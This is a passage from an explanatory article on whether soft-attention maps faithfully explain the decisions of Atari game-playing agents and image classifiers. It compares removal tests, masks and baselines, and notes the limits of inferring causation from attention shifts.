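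Beylier and colleagues state that such profiles can't show on their own whether the agent uses the highlighted features. They therefore also test the agent's behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in *Breakout*, and report that differences between profiles corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, so these results are not direct evidence about attention weights. Their approach also explains an agent's general tendencies better than its individual actions.

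Other methods test the map as they produce it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes masks trained to keep as little information from the image as possible without changing the agent's prediction. It also describes a 2024 method that compares the reward an agent obtains from a normal state with the reward from a masked one. These masks are closer to a sufficiency test than to soft attention, whose weights are not trained to be a sufficient explanation.

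A removal test with a random control has been run on a model trained partly by reinforcement learning, but that model answers questions about pictures. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the image regions with the most attention, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Random regions are a weak baseline, but a difference of 41 points is hard to dismiss. The result shows that the attended regions were necessary for many of the answers. The cut-off test on the Atari agent didn't examine whether attended regions were necessary, and Hundal and colleagues didn't run this kind of removal test on their game-playing agents.

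### What changes between labels and actions

The table compares the two DeepMind models, although most of it applies to other classifiers and agents as well.

| | Image classifier | Game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is explained | One label for one photograph | Action probabilities and a value estimate at every step |
| Training signal | The correct label | Points, often long after the action that earned them |
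| Time and memory | Up to 16 steps on an unchanging photograph, always from the same starting state | A new frame at every step, with memory in both the grid and the controller |
| Available interventions | Changing pixels or attention weights | The same, and changing the state of the game, then letting play continue |
| Measure of harm | Lower probability of the label, or lower accuracy | Changed action probabilities at once, or a lower score later |

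Some of these differences make the agent's maps more credible as explanations. The agent's encoder is shallow, so each cell mostly represents a small part of the current frame, while ResNet-152 is deep enough for every cell to receive information from the whole photograph. The agent's attention weights are therefore easier to connect with places on the screen, as long as its memory hasn't carried in too much information from elsewhere.

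Being able to change the game is a greater advantage. The game can redraw the screen without the ghost, so researchers don't have to choose pixels to fill the gap, and the new frame looks like any other. They can record the immediate change in the action probabilities, then let the game run to see the consequences. This makes claims about agents easier to test, but the strongest published claims about soft attention in agents rest mainly on watching the agents play.

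Playing whole games also tests the maps in thousands of different situations, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of a game. If the agent plays equally well using only the bright cells, that is stronger evidence for the maps than the same result on a few frames. But the agent can also recover from mistakes or choose another action that works just as well, so its score can stay the same even if its decisions change.

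The classifier and the agent both have a single route through the attention layer, so this is not an advantage of reinforcement learning. In one respect, the classifier's weights are better determined. Its value vectors have 2,080 features for 784 cells, so different weights will generally produce a different weighted sum. The agent's value vectors have 184 features for 540 cells, so its attention map can change in at least 355 independent ways without changing the weighted sum.

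Learning from reward doesn't solve the problem of contrast either. A ghost on the left may count against moving left and in favour of moving right, but the agent uses the same four attention maps for both actions and for the value estimate. An action's score also can't be split exactly into separate contributions, because the layers after the answers are non-linear.

Other differences make the agent's maps more convincing without making them more faithful. An Atari screen contains a few moving objects on a plain background, and most of them matter to the game, so almost any map that follows moving objects will look sensible. A map of the pixels that changed since the previous frame would follow the ball, the ghosts and the player without using any information about the agent. Such a map would be a natural baseline, like the centred map for photographs, but Mott and colleagues didn't compare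 their maps with one.

When attention shifts just before an action, the shift did not necessarily cause the action. If the attention reaches a ghost and Ms. Pac-Man turns away a moment later, she appears to turn because the agent attended to the ghost. But the approaching ghost could have caused both events, with the information that changed her direction coming from another cell or from memory. Testing this would require setting the attention weights on the ghost to zero at that frame and checking whether she still turns.
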